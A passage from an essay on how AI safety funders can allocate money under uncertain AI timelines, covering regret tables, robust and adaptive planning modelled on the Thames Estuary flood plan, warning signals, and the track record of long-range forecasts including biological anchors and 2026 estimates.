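Another problem is that people who expect AI at different dates may trade only because they disagree about the date. Suppose one group gives a 40% chance that AI won't have arrived by 2032, and another gives 80%. The first borrows $1 million from the second today and promises to repay $1.5 million in 2032 if AI hasn't arrived. The first group expects to repay $0.6 million on average, while the second expects to receive $1.2 million, so both expect to gain. But the trade is a bet, and for a funder who owns both budgets, it only changes which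 group spends which money. The funder would do better to form its own view of when AI will arrive.

Karnofsky's version of bargaining avoids this by asking what the two sides would have agreed to before they knew the facts. People who care most about the long-term future might have accepted less money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be low, in return for more if it turned out to be high. A funder could honour that bargain today, which would let a forecast change the size of an AI safety budget without anyone having to compare the value of human lives with that of chickens. But Karnofsky left the thresholds, which are the hard part, as X% and Y%.

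Sempere would rather estimate the relative value of grants across causes, then divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good. He guesses this would cost less than $10 million, which is very little for a foundation with tens of billions. He was working for a group that makes such estimates. He thinks they are well developed for global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes much of AI safety.

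A dispute over animals suggests how hard this would be. The essay *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* asked Open Philanthropy to state exactly how much more it values a person's welfare than an animal's. Emily Oehlsen, who then led its health and wellbeing grants, replied in 2023 that Open Philanthropy put the gap between the next animal grant and the next human one within a factor of ten, which was within its margin of error. The essay's estimate was a factor of a thousand. Oehlsen was also unsure whether Open Philanthropy should try to close the gap at all.

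Coefficient does try to equalise returns where it trusts the comparison, such as between GiveWell's recommendations and its own health grants. Even there, its leaders disagree about diversification. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that Berger sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer grants as a form of worldview diversification, while Otis Reid, who leads the health work, thinks the calculations already include that value. The two also have different AI timelines but agreed on a single budget.

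Funders could also choose different worldviews. In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, Chappell (2024) thinks the usual list gives a poor reason for funding human health over animals. He would divide giving into reducing suffering, reliably building up human capacities, and long shots with very high stakes. The choice between the last two depends mainly on how much a funder trusts its own estimates. AI safety would presumably count as a long shot, though some of it fits less well if AI has an even chance of arriving within five years. Chappell considers the questions behind his categories largely empirical. That makes them easier to take seriously than a dispute over whether animals matter, but it weakens the case for separate budgets, since a funder can put probabilities on empirical questions.

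### Spreading money to avoid failure

Investors diversify partly because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. Karnofsky thinks a philanthropist has much less reason to do this, because making a grant that does no good isn't nearly as bad for a philanthropist as bankruptcy is for an investor. Diminishing returns still justify some spreading, even for a funder who doesn't mind risk.

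Suppose returns don't diminish, and a funder can put $10 million into one project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, or $1 million into each of ten unrelated projects with a 10% chance of doing 10 units. The expected good is 10 units either way, but spreading the money raises the chance of achieving something from 10% to 65%. A funder who cares only about expected good has no reason to give up any of it for that higher chance. It might still give up a little to learn from the results, since Karnofsky points out that a funder whose bets never succeed can't tell bad judgment from bad luck. Spreading money works less well within AI safety, because fifty grants that all need AI to arrive after 2035 will fail together if it arrives in 2030.

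If a funder's only aim is to prevent one particular catastrophe, ordinary risk aversion gives it no reason to favor grants whose effects are more certain. A grant with a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 12 percentage points, and no effect otherwise, lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 1.2 points, which is more than a grant certain to cut it by 1 point. Everyone exposed to the catastrophe should prefer the uncertain grant, however much they fear the outcome, because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so only its probability matters. A donor would choose the certain grant only if they wanted to be sure they had helped.

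A better reason for caution is that funders can't fully trust their own estimates. In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell suggests that weighing every moral theory by its stakes and then going "all in" may suit ideal reasoners but is too risky for everyone else. The second grant's advantage disappears if its true chance of success is 8% instead of 10%, and few grantmakers can tell an 8% chance from a 10% one.

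## Plans that hold up whatever the date

A funder who doesn't trust its probabilities can look for a plan that would do acceptably in every credible future, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them. Planners usually start with a forecast and choose an action to suit it. Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation calls this "predict then act" and recommends the reverse, which is to propose a plan, look for conditions in which it would go badly, and then revise it. People may then agree on what to fund next year even if they never agree on when AI will arrive.

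### A regret table

Regret is the gap between the good a plan does and the good the best available plan would have done in the same circumstances. Suppose a funder is choosing among three portfolios. Fast pays for tests of current models and emergency plans for governments. Slow pays for doctorates and new institutes. Mixed pays for some of each, and for experienced groups that can switch between the two kinds of work. The table shows how much good each would do, in invented units, with the regret in brackets.

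| Portfolio | Early arrival | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | 2 (10) | 10 |
| Slow | 1 (9) | 7 (0) | 12 (0) | 9 |
| Mixed | 7 (3) | 6 (1) | 7 (5) | 5 |

A funder using the minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Mixed. A funder who maximises expected value needs a forecast first, and the choice of plan depends on that forecast.

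| Chance of early / middle / late arrival | Fast | Slow | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 4.4 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

Mixed does 0.7 units less good than Fast under the top forecast and 1.2 units less than Slow under the bottom one, or 9% and 15% less than the achievable good. In return, it protects the funder from larger losses if the forecast is wrong. If the funder buys Fast and the bottom forecast is right, it gets 4.4 units instead of 7.8. If it buys Slow and the top forecast is right, it gets 3.9 instead of 7.4.

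That trade-off looks reasonable for anyone who is unsure which forecast to believe. Mixed has the highest expected value of the three plans whenever the funder gives the top forecast between 30% and 76% of the weight, so a funder can choose Mixed by averaging the forecasts, without using the regret rule.

The rule also ignores probability even when it should affect the decision. If early arrival had a 90% chance, middle 7% and late 3%, Fast would do 9.3 units of good on average and Mixed 6.9, but the rule would still pick Mixed. The funder still has to judge probability when choosing which futures are credible enough to include, and that choice can change the result. Without the column for late arrival, Fast and Mixed tie, each with a largest regret of 3.

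Another problem is that the choice can depend on a plan the funder doesn't fund. Suppose someone adds a permanent endowment to the options, and it would do 20 units of good if AI arrives late and none otherwise. Mixed's regret in the late case rises to 13, while Slow's largest regret is still 9 and the endowment's is 10, so the rule switches from Mixed to Slow. A minimum standard avoids this. If the funder requires at least 5 units at every date, only Mixed passes, with or without the endowment. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and no plan would pass if it were set at 7.

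### Finding out where a plan fails

Robust Decision Making, the method Lempert and others developed at RAND, uses computers to make such comparisons across far more futures. Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006) describe it in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*. Analysts propose candidate strategies and look for clusters of futures in which each one does badly. They then work out what the planner would give up by hedging against those futures, and repeat the process with better candidates.

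A funder would vary assumptions such as the arrival date, how long new groups take to become useful, and whether AI companies keep selling access to their best models. Suppose it finds that early arrival alone rarely ruins its plan to start new groups, but that the plan fails when AI arrives before 2031 and the groups are slow to hire. A list of the arrival years in which the plan fails would not show that hiring matters. Knowing this, the funder can give its first grants to groups that already have good managers.

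Funders then only need to estimate which of three ranges the chance of early arrival falls in. If the remaining probability in the regret table is split equally between middle and late arrival, Mixed has the highest expected value when the chance of early arrival is between 33% and 54%, Slow when it is lower, and Fast when it is higher. If "early" means within five years, Greenblatt's even odds favour Mixed and Ord's 1 in 5 favours Slow, though they have somewhat different levels of AI in mind. To agree on a portfolio, they would only have to settle whether the chance is above or below one in three.

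The method still needs an estimate of how much good each plan would do in each future. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to choosing a mix of munitions. This is fairly similar to choosing grants, because a military has to divide its budget before it knows which war it will fight. But a military can base its estimates on missile tests, while nobody has a tested model of how a doctoral programme lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe.

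A funder should vary its estimates of how much good each plan would do as widely as it varies the dates. The Mixed plan holds up well under this test. Its payoff in the early case could fall from 7 to just above 1 before Slow became the better choice under the regret rule. A donor with $2 million can run this test in a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

### How London plans for a rising sea

A plan can also change as evidence comes in. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) recommends that planners set out a long-term vision, commit to actions for the near future, and agree on a framework for choosing later ones. Every action eventually stops being good enough, at what Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call an adaptation tipping point. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, and choose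 the signals they will use to decide when to switch from one sequence to another.

Planners can define a tipping point by a condition, such as half a metre of sea-level rise, and leave the year open. This matters to a funder because when the forecast changes, the date of the switch moves but the rest of the plan can stay the same.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used this approach on the Thames since 2012. Its plan covers 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and gates, including the Thames Barrier, which closes to keep storm tides out of London. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan fixes how high the defences must be at each phase and changes only the dates. One limit is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts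 government to reconsider long-term flood plans* gives sea-level rises of about 1 metre and 1.5 metres as the thresholds for later improvements.

The Environment Agency checks ten indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. Its 2021 review found that the sea in the estuary had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what changed after the first full review.

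| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also found that planning the downstream work would take 10 to 15 years instead of 5, so planning for work due in 2040 has to begin by 2030. It had originally favoured two options for the barrier, but it kept all the options open because their costs and benefits had become more similar.

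This is roughly how such a plan ought to work. The reviews brought two deadlines forward by 10 and 15 years while they were still far off. But even this may not be enough. According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, senior agency officials told the Financial Times in August 2026 that London could need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. Heavier use is wearing out the present one faster than expected.

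A replacement could take up to 30 years to build. If it does, construction has to start between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 would come at least ten years too late, even though engineers measure this hazard in millimetres a year.

A funder who adopts adaptive planning is relying mostly on its logic, because there is little evidence that these methods lead to better results. Nobody can observe how London would have prepared with a conventional plan, and the Thames plan's largest decisions are still to come. Lempert, Groves and colleagues showed that their method can generate robust strategies, but not that organisations that use it do better over the following decades.

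### Grants in stages

The simplest way for a funder to copy the Thames plan is to commit to one stage at a time. A funder who wants to support doctoral students until 2036 could promise each new student a full scholarship and decide every year whether to admit another group. The funder could then stop after any intake without withdrawing support from current students.

Putting a review date inside a grant is more costly. Suppose a funder can give a five-year programme $2 million with no conditions, or pay the same amount in equal yearly parts with a review after two years. The programme does 10 units of good if AI is late and none if it is early. With the review, it does only 8 units, because some good applicants won't move for a job that may last two years. But if a warning has come by then, the funder can take back the remaining $1.2 million and spend it on urgent work worth 6 units. Let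 *w* be the chance of a warning in time. The review is worthwhile if

$$8(1-w)+6w>10(1-w)$$

which means *w* has to be above 25%. If the review costs the programme only half a unit of good, a chance of about 8% is enough. A funder can keep that cost down by saying in advance what would end the grant, renewing it in every other case, and giving staff six months' pay if it does end.

Funders should keep some money out of these grants in case they get a late warning that AGI is near. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* includes the same idea in its spending model for donors to other causes. In the model, donors who get a year's notice of AGI spend everything they have left on work that helps immediately.

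### Signals that would move money

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, apply this way of thinking to AI directly. Their review, which RAND published in April, treats forecasts as a way to choose scenarios to prepare for, and gives little weight to any particular year. (Language models did most of the drafting, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

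They divide policies by how much each depends on when AI arrives. Technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems are useful whenever that happens, so they would prioritize both whatever people believe about timelines. A strict safety rule that must take effect soon makes sense only if AI is close, so they ask anyone who supports one to state that assumption and revisit it. They partly accept the argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, but point out that this reasoning could justify almost any precaution if the possible catastrophe is big enough.

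RAND's main advice to research funders is to pay for work that reduces the uncertainties that matter most for decisions, such as better forecasting methods and better measures of what AI can do. The regret table gives a rough idea of how much that work might be worth. A funder who thinks the two forecasts equally likely gets 6.65 units on average by choosing Mixed. If it could learn which forecast was right before choosing, it would get 7.6, so it should be willing to spend up to an eighth of its budget to find out. Real research would settle much less of the question and might finish too late. RAND has an interest in the recommendation, since it does some of this work and lists itself among the organisations that do.

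Sarma and colleagues suggest two signals that should make people reconsider plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. A funder could build a short list around these and add some signals of later arrival. The responses here and the last two signals are only illustrations.

| Signal | What the funder would consider |
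|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks without help | Pausing new grants whose first results are more than three years away |
| AI automates more than half of AI research | Releasing the reserve to existing grantees |
| AI barely improves for two years at finishing long tasks | Paying for more doctorates and institutes |
| AI shares lose half their value | Protecting promised renewals, and helping good groups that have lost other donors |

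The software signal may already have appeared in the results on big software projects that led Greenblatt to shorten his forecast in April. But people could argue for months about whether those projects count, or how much help the AI had. The research signal is even harder to use, because AI companies are best placed to measure it and may be reluctant to share the figure. A test can also stop being informative. The evaluation group METR had to start building a new version of its test, which measures how long a task AI can complete, because Anthropic's Mythos model had reached the top of the old one.

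Sarma and colleagues warn against letting signals trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and many difficult tests without any single result causing a dramatic change in policy. A sensible compromise is for a signal to trigger a meeting within two weeks, where the funder must either move money or write down why it won't.

A fast-moving technology leaves a funder little time to respond to a warning signal. The signal has to come early enough for the funder to notice it, decide what to do and get the work started. Suppose a funder reviews its signals once a year, takes two months to approve a grant, and supports a group that needs six months to hire. It may need 20 months to respond. Quarterly reviews would cut this to 11 months, which is still longer than the six-month lead over a careless rival in Cook and Corlouer's example. Monthly reviews, approvals agreed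 in advance and a group that can reassign its own staff within a month would cut it to two months.

The whole approach could fail if advanced AI arrives early. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and conclude that people should start immediately and prioritize quick actions. The hedge in Mixed therefore works only if the funder pays for some urgent work before any signal appears.

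### Grants that survive short timelines

Funders in other fields face a similar problem. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, puts at least a 50% chance on transformative AI within one to six years. Conrad makes grants for meat alternatives, and wants funders in fields such as global health and animal welfare to make more grants that would still be useful if transformative AI came soon. He wrote the post quickly and was about 70% confident in some version of its thesis.

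Conrad draws a comparison with the 2024 American election. Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, but Conrad thinks most global health and climate funders had not prepared for what would follow if he won. The new administration then dismantled USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, and Congress repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act, the main American climate law.

The example is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that funders should rely less on probabilities. The funders in the example had a usable forecast and a known date, and apparently made too little use of both. Suppose a plan for the loss of American aid would have given up 1 unit of good and saved 5 if Trump won. The plan would have been worth making at any probability of his winning above 20%. Preparing for AI is harder because nobody knows the date, and funders know less about what they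 would need to do afterwards.

Conrad also recommends looking for projects that could do 10 to 100 times as much good as a funder's usual grants if AI arrives soon. These may be excellent grants, but they are bets on early arrival rather than robust plans, and a funder should judge them by their probability and payoff.

His most useful suggestion is to ask which obstacle would matter most if AI made research much faster. If AI solved the technical problems of growing meat from cells, companies would still need regulatory approval to sell it, so grants for policy work would become more valuable. An AI safety funder can ask the same question. Once programming is cheap, the main obstacle may be finding people who can check the results, or persuading a government to act on them.

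## How accurate long-range forecasts have been, including forecasts of AI

In the regret table, hedging with the Mixed portfolio gave up 9% or 15% of the achievable good, depending on which forecast turned out right. A funder should accept that loss if ten-year forecasts are often badly wrong, but would do better to pick one forecast and follow it if they are usually close.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts in its grantmaking. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few and paid one research team for a follow-up, but concluded that he could learn little from any of this work.

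### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". To score it, someone would first have to decide whether, for example, a computer that beats people at chess has a high IQ. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 against the measured figure, which was about 370.

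Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that might have settled it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a poor result if they gave each one 90%. And without a simple rule to compare forecasts with, such as assuming that the current trend will continue, nobody can tell whether the forecaster was skilled or the questions were easy.

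Muehlhauser had other complaints about the studies. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Researchers who compared forecasting methods seldom ran proper experiments, so their results can't show why one method did better than another. The questions often had little in common with the ones a grantmaker asks. So a funder can't use the general record to decide whether to trust a ten-year forecast.

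The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political forecasts, but few of his questions covered long periods. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he wrote his 2005 book. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less at longer horizons than he had expected, although people sometimes cite the book for the claim that expert accuracy falls toward chance by about five years out.

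### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

A small set of longer forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

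The measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between each probability and what happened, averaged over all the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-x_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table also gives the score of a simple rule that assigns every case the true average rate of change for the period. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

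| Years ahead | Nuclear: simple rule | Non-experts | Experts | Borders: simple rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, experts on nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, which is not a meaningful difference. Error grew 2.5 times faster with time on the border questions than on the proliferation questions.

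These forecasts did contain information about events ten years out. On borders, both groups had about a third less error than the simple rule at ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25. Nuclear experts had about two-thirds less error at ten years and still had half as much at 25. (The published scores have only two decimal places, so these fractions are rough.)

The samples are very small. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 group were proliferation experts, and nine people were experts on borders. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the experts' advantage depends a good deal on a few cases. In their 25-year forecasts, experts gave the countries that went nuclear an average chance of 72%, while non-experts gave them 52%. Everyone spent only about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage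 points. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero.

### Why AI is a harder subject

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A forecaster could score well by predicting that most countries would stay as they were, and could spot the exceptions with a few questions, such as whether a country had an active nuclear weapons programme and believed its survival was at stake. Physicists had also known for decades what it takes to build a bomb.

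Transformative AI is hard to forecast because it has never happened, so there is no past rate to start from, and nobody knows exactly what building it requires. The computing power used for AI also multiplies every year, so small errors in the assumed growth rate produce large errors in a ten-year forecast.

The study's closest parallel to AI is a question about nuclear war, which also had no precedent in the period forecasters could use as a guide. In 1997, proliferation experts gave an 11% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years, and non-experts gave 18%. The experts scored better because there was no such war. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for non-experts. With only one outcome to judge by, nobody can tell whether the experts understood the risk better or were lucky. Funders will have the same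 difficulty judging AI forecasters after AI arrives.

One finding is useful for any subject. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening within *T* periods is

$$P=1-(1-f)^T$$

If the yearly chance of AI arriving stays constant, a 20% chance in the next five years implies 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their estimates for the longer periods by less than this assumption implies. Funders can easily ask for all three numbers and check whether they are consistent. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect the yearly chance to rise or fall, but a funder should ask for them.

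### A tournament that underestimated AI

The best test of AI forecasts so far began in 2022, when 169 people joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 were experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The table shows the chances each group gave to four AI results that later happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

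| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The experts' forecasts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. The four results aren't independent tests, because better language models drove all of them. A funder who trusted both groups equally on AI before these results, and who treats the four as a single result about three times as likely on the experts' view, should now give the experts about 75% of the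 weight.

That advantage didn't extend to other subjects. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These forecasters didn't generally underestimate technology, so a funder can't adjust all their technology forecasts as if they did.

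Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, partly because many questions again concerned rare events or slow trends. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Anyone paying for an elaborate forecast should ask for a simple trend extrapolation to compare it with.

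In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the main risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-range risk to believe, but a funder can't use these results to decide whether the people who fear AI most, or least, are right.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, left both sides' views roughly unchanged. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They may have seen something others missed, or felt freer to be extreme because nobody could check their answers for decades.

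### The forecast that made AI a priority

Open Philanthropy needed a view of AI timelines long before these results were available. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He used the term for AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by being able to do most of the jobs people had in 2016 at similar cost. He was fairly confident that a very thorough investigation would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%.

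Karnofsky had little evidence to go on. In the survey he thought most useful, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions by 2024, but he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers who were close friends of his, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He acknowledged that all three were early in their careers and did not represent the field.

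Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036. Nobody can score it yet, and a minimum of 10% would be consistent with either outcome. The 10% figure looks low now, since even Ord's broad distribution has a median of 2038. AI already settles famous questions in mathematics but doesn't yet do most paid jobs.

Still, the forecast was precise enough for the decision. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he would have funded work on AI risk even if the chance within 20 years were negligible, but would have given it a lower priority. He only had to know that the chance was not negligible, which is far easier to get right than a median date and was enough to start a programme that took years to build.

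### Biological anchors

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had set up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its giving. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team wanted its arguments to be ones that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust its staff could follow and find mistakes in. The team's best-known product was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called biological anchors, which put the median date for transformative AI around 2050.

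Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons including the computing a human brain does and all the computing animal brains did over the course of evolution. She then projected how fast developers' "effective compute" would grow, which is their computing power adjusted for how efficiently their programs use it. Her forecast was the date when developers could afford the training.

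According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the forecasts in the Bio Anchors report were right about much of the spending on data centres and the steady gains that came from it. But they were based on effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and the figure was 10.7-fold in later data. Most of the gap came from better algorithms, which made training about 200% more efficient each year rather than the 30% used in the report.

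A simplified calculation shows the effect. If effective compute has to grow by *n* factors of ten, and grows *g*-fold each year, the wait is

$$\text{years}=\frac{n}{\log_{10} g}$$

Suppose there were twelve factors of ten to go in 2020. The wait is about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens the 22-year wait to 13 years, so that input accounts for most of the difference. The full model gave later dates, partly because it assumed that spending growth would eventually slow. A mistake about the amount of computing needed changes the wait much less. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the wait grows by less than two years at 3.6-fold growth and by one year at 10.7-fold.

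Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on one paper, which found that the computing needed for a fixed image-recognition task had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress than that because the task was narrow and easy to improve on, but progress on the most advanced models turned out to be much faster.

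*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* criticizes the retrospective, arguing that estimating the amount of computing needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. She may have, but nobody has yet built the system whose requirements she was estimating. In the simplified calculation, though, her estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred thousand to move the date by ten years, the shift that the growth rates account for.

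A funder reading reviews of Cotra's report at the time would have had trouble telling whether its dates were too early or too late. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*, a prize-winning critique, gave reasons to doubt that the AI designs of 2022 would scale up to AGI at all, which suggested later dates. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, the 2022 post in which Cotra moved her median to 2040, had heard that algorithms were improving much faster than her report assumed, which suggested earlier dates. The commenter was right, and the rate of algorithmic progress was the input that mattered most.

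Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about 2030. An error of that size matters for a budget. Under the simple spending rule, in which the best rate is one divided by the average wait, a funder would spend about 3% of its capital a year if the average wait were 30 years and 10% if it were ten. A funder that commissions a forecast should ask which input has been studied least relative to its effect on the date, and pay for more research on that input first. Cotra had already identified that input in the report.

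### Estimates at the end of 2026

Published forecasts now differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The first two rows of the table come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project. The others come from the review by Sarma and colleagues, which includes figures from the forecasting website Metaculus and a survey of AI researchers.

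| What has to happen | Date of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI meets Metaculus's set criteria for general intelligence, some of which include robotics | Early 2026 | Around 2030 |
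| Machines outperform people at every task | 2023 survey | Median of 2047 |
| Machines have taken over all human work | 2023 survey | Median of 2116 |

The survey is the weakest guide of the three. It is three years old, and its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was already 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. The same researchers gave dates 69 years apart for the last two rows, although machines that do every task better would seem able to take over all the work fairly soon. Some of that gap is the time needed to put the machines to use, but rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

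The AI Futures Project's estimate is the newest and least settled. Its forecasters had pushed their dates back by January 2026, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they brought their dates forward sharply.

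The main reason was a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (roughly 2^0.8). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

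METR would not have been surprised by a true total anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If the total was 1.3, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for May in one version of their model. In that case, there may have been no sudden acceleration over the summer. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change the overall conclusion.

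Forecasts for a single year have also missed. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by December the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to anything below about 15 hours. Within weeks, a new model had reached about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra had decided that her forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

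Some evidence also supports later dates. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes in its review of the year that AI still struggles to run a business, and gives four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off. An AI that writes excellent code may still be a poor manager, and the definitions in the table that cover every kind of work require both skills.

### How far to shift a forecast

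Most of these mistakes were in the same direction, with AI advancing faster than people expected. But some forecasters have expected progress too soon, which is a reason not to move every forecast earlier. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably good arguments that AI might handle eight-hour software tasks by that August. In August, Greenblatt estimated that progress on such tasks that year had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

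The correction should therefore depend on who made the forecast. A funder using the 2023 survey should move its dates earlier by many years, because the researchers answered before most of the recent progress. Superforecasters' 2022 views on AI need a similar correction. But Lifland and colleagues have already accounted for the latest surprise, so moving their dates earlier again would count the same evidence twice.

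Their forecasts need adjusting in the other direction, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose a funder accepts a 50% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The funder should then use a 40% chance (80% of 50%) in its budget.

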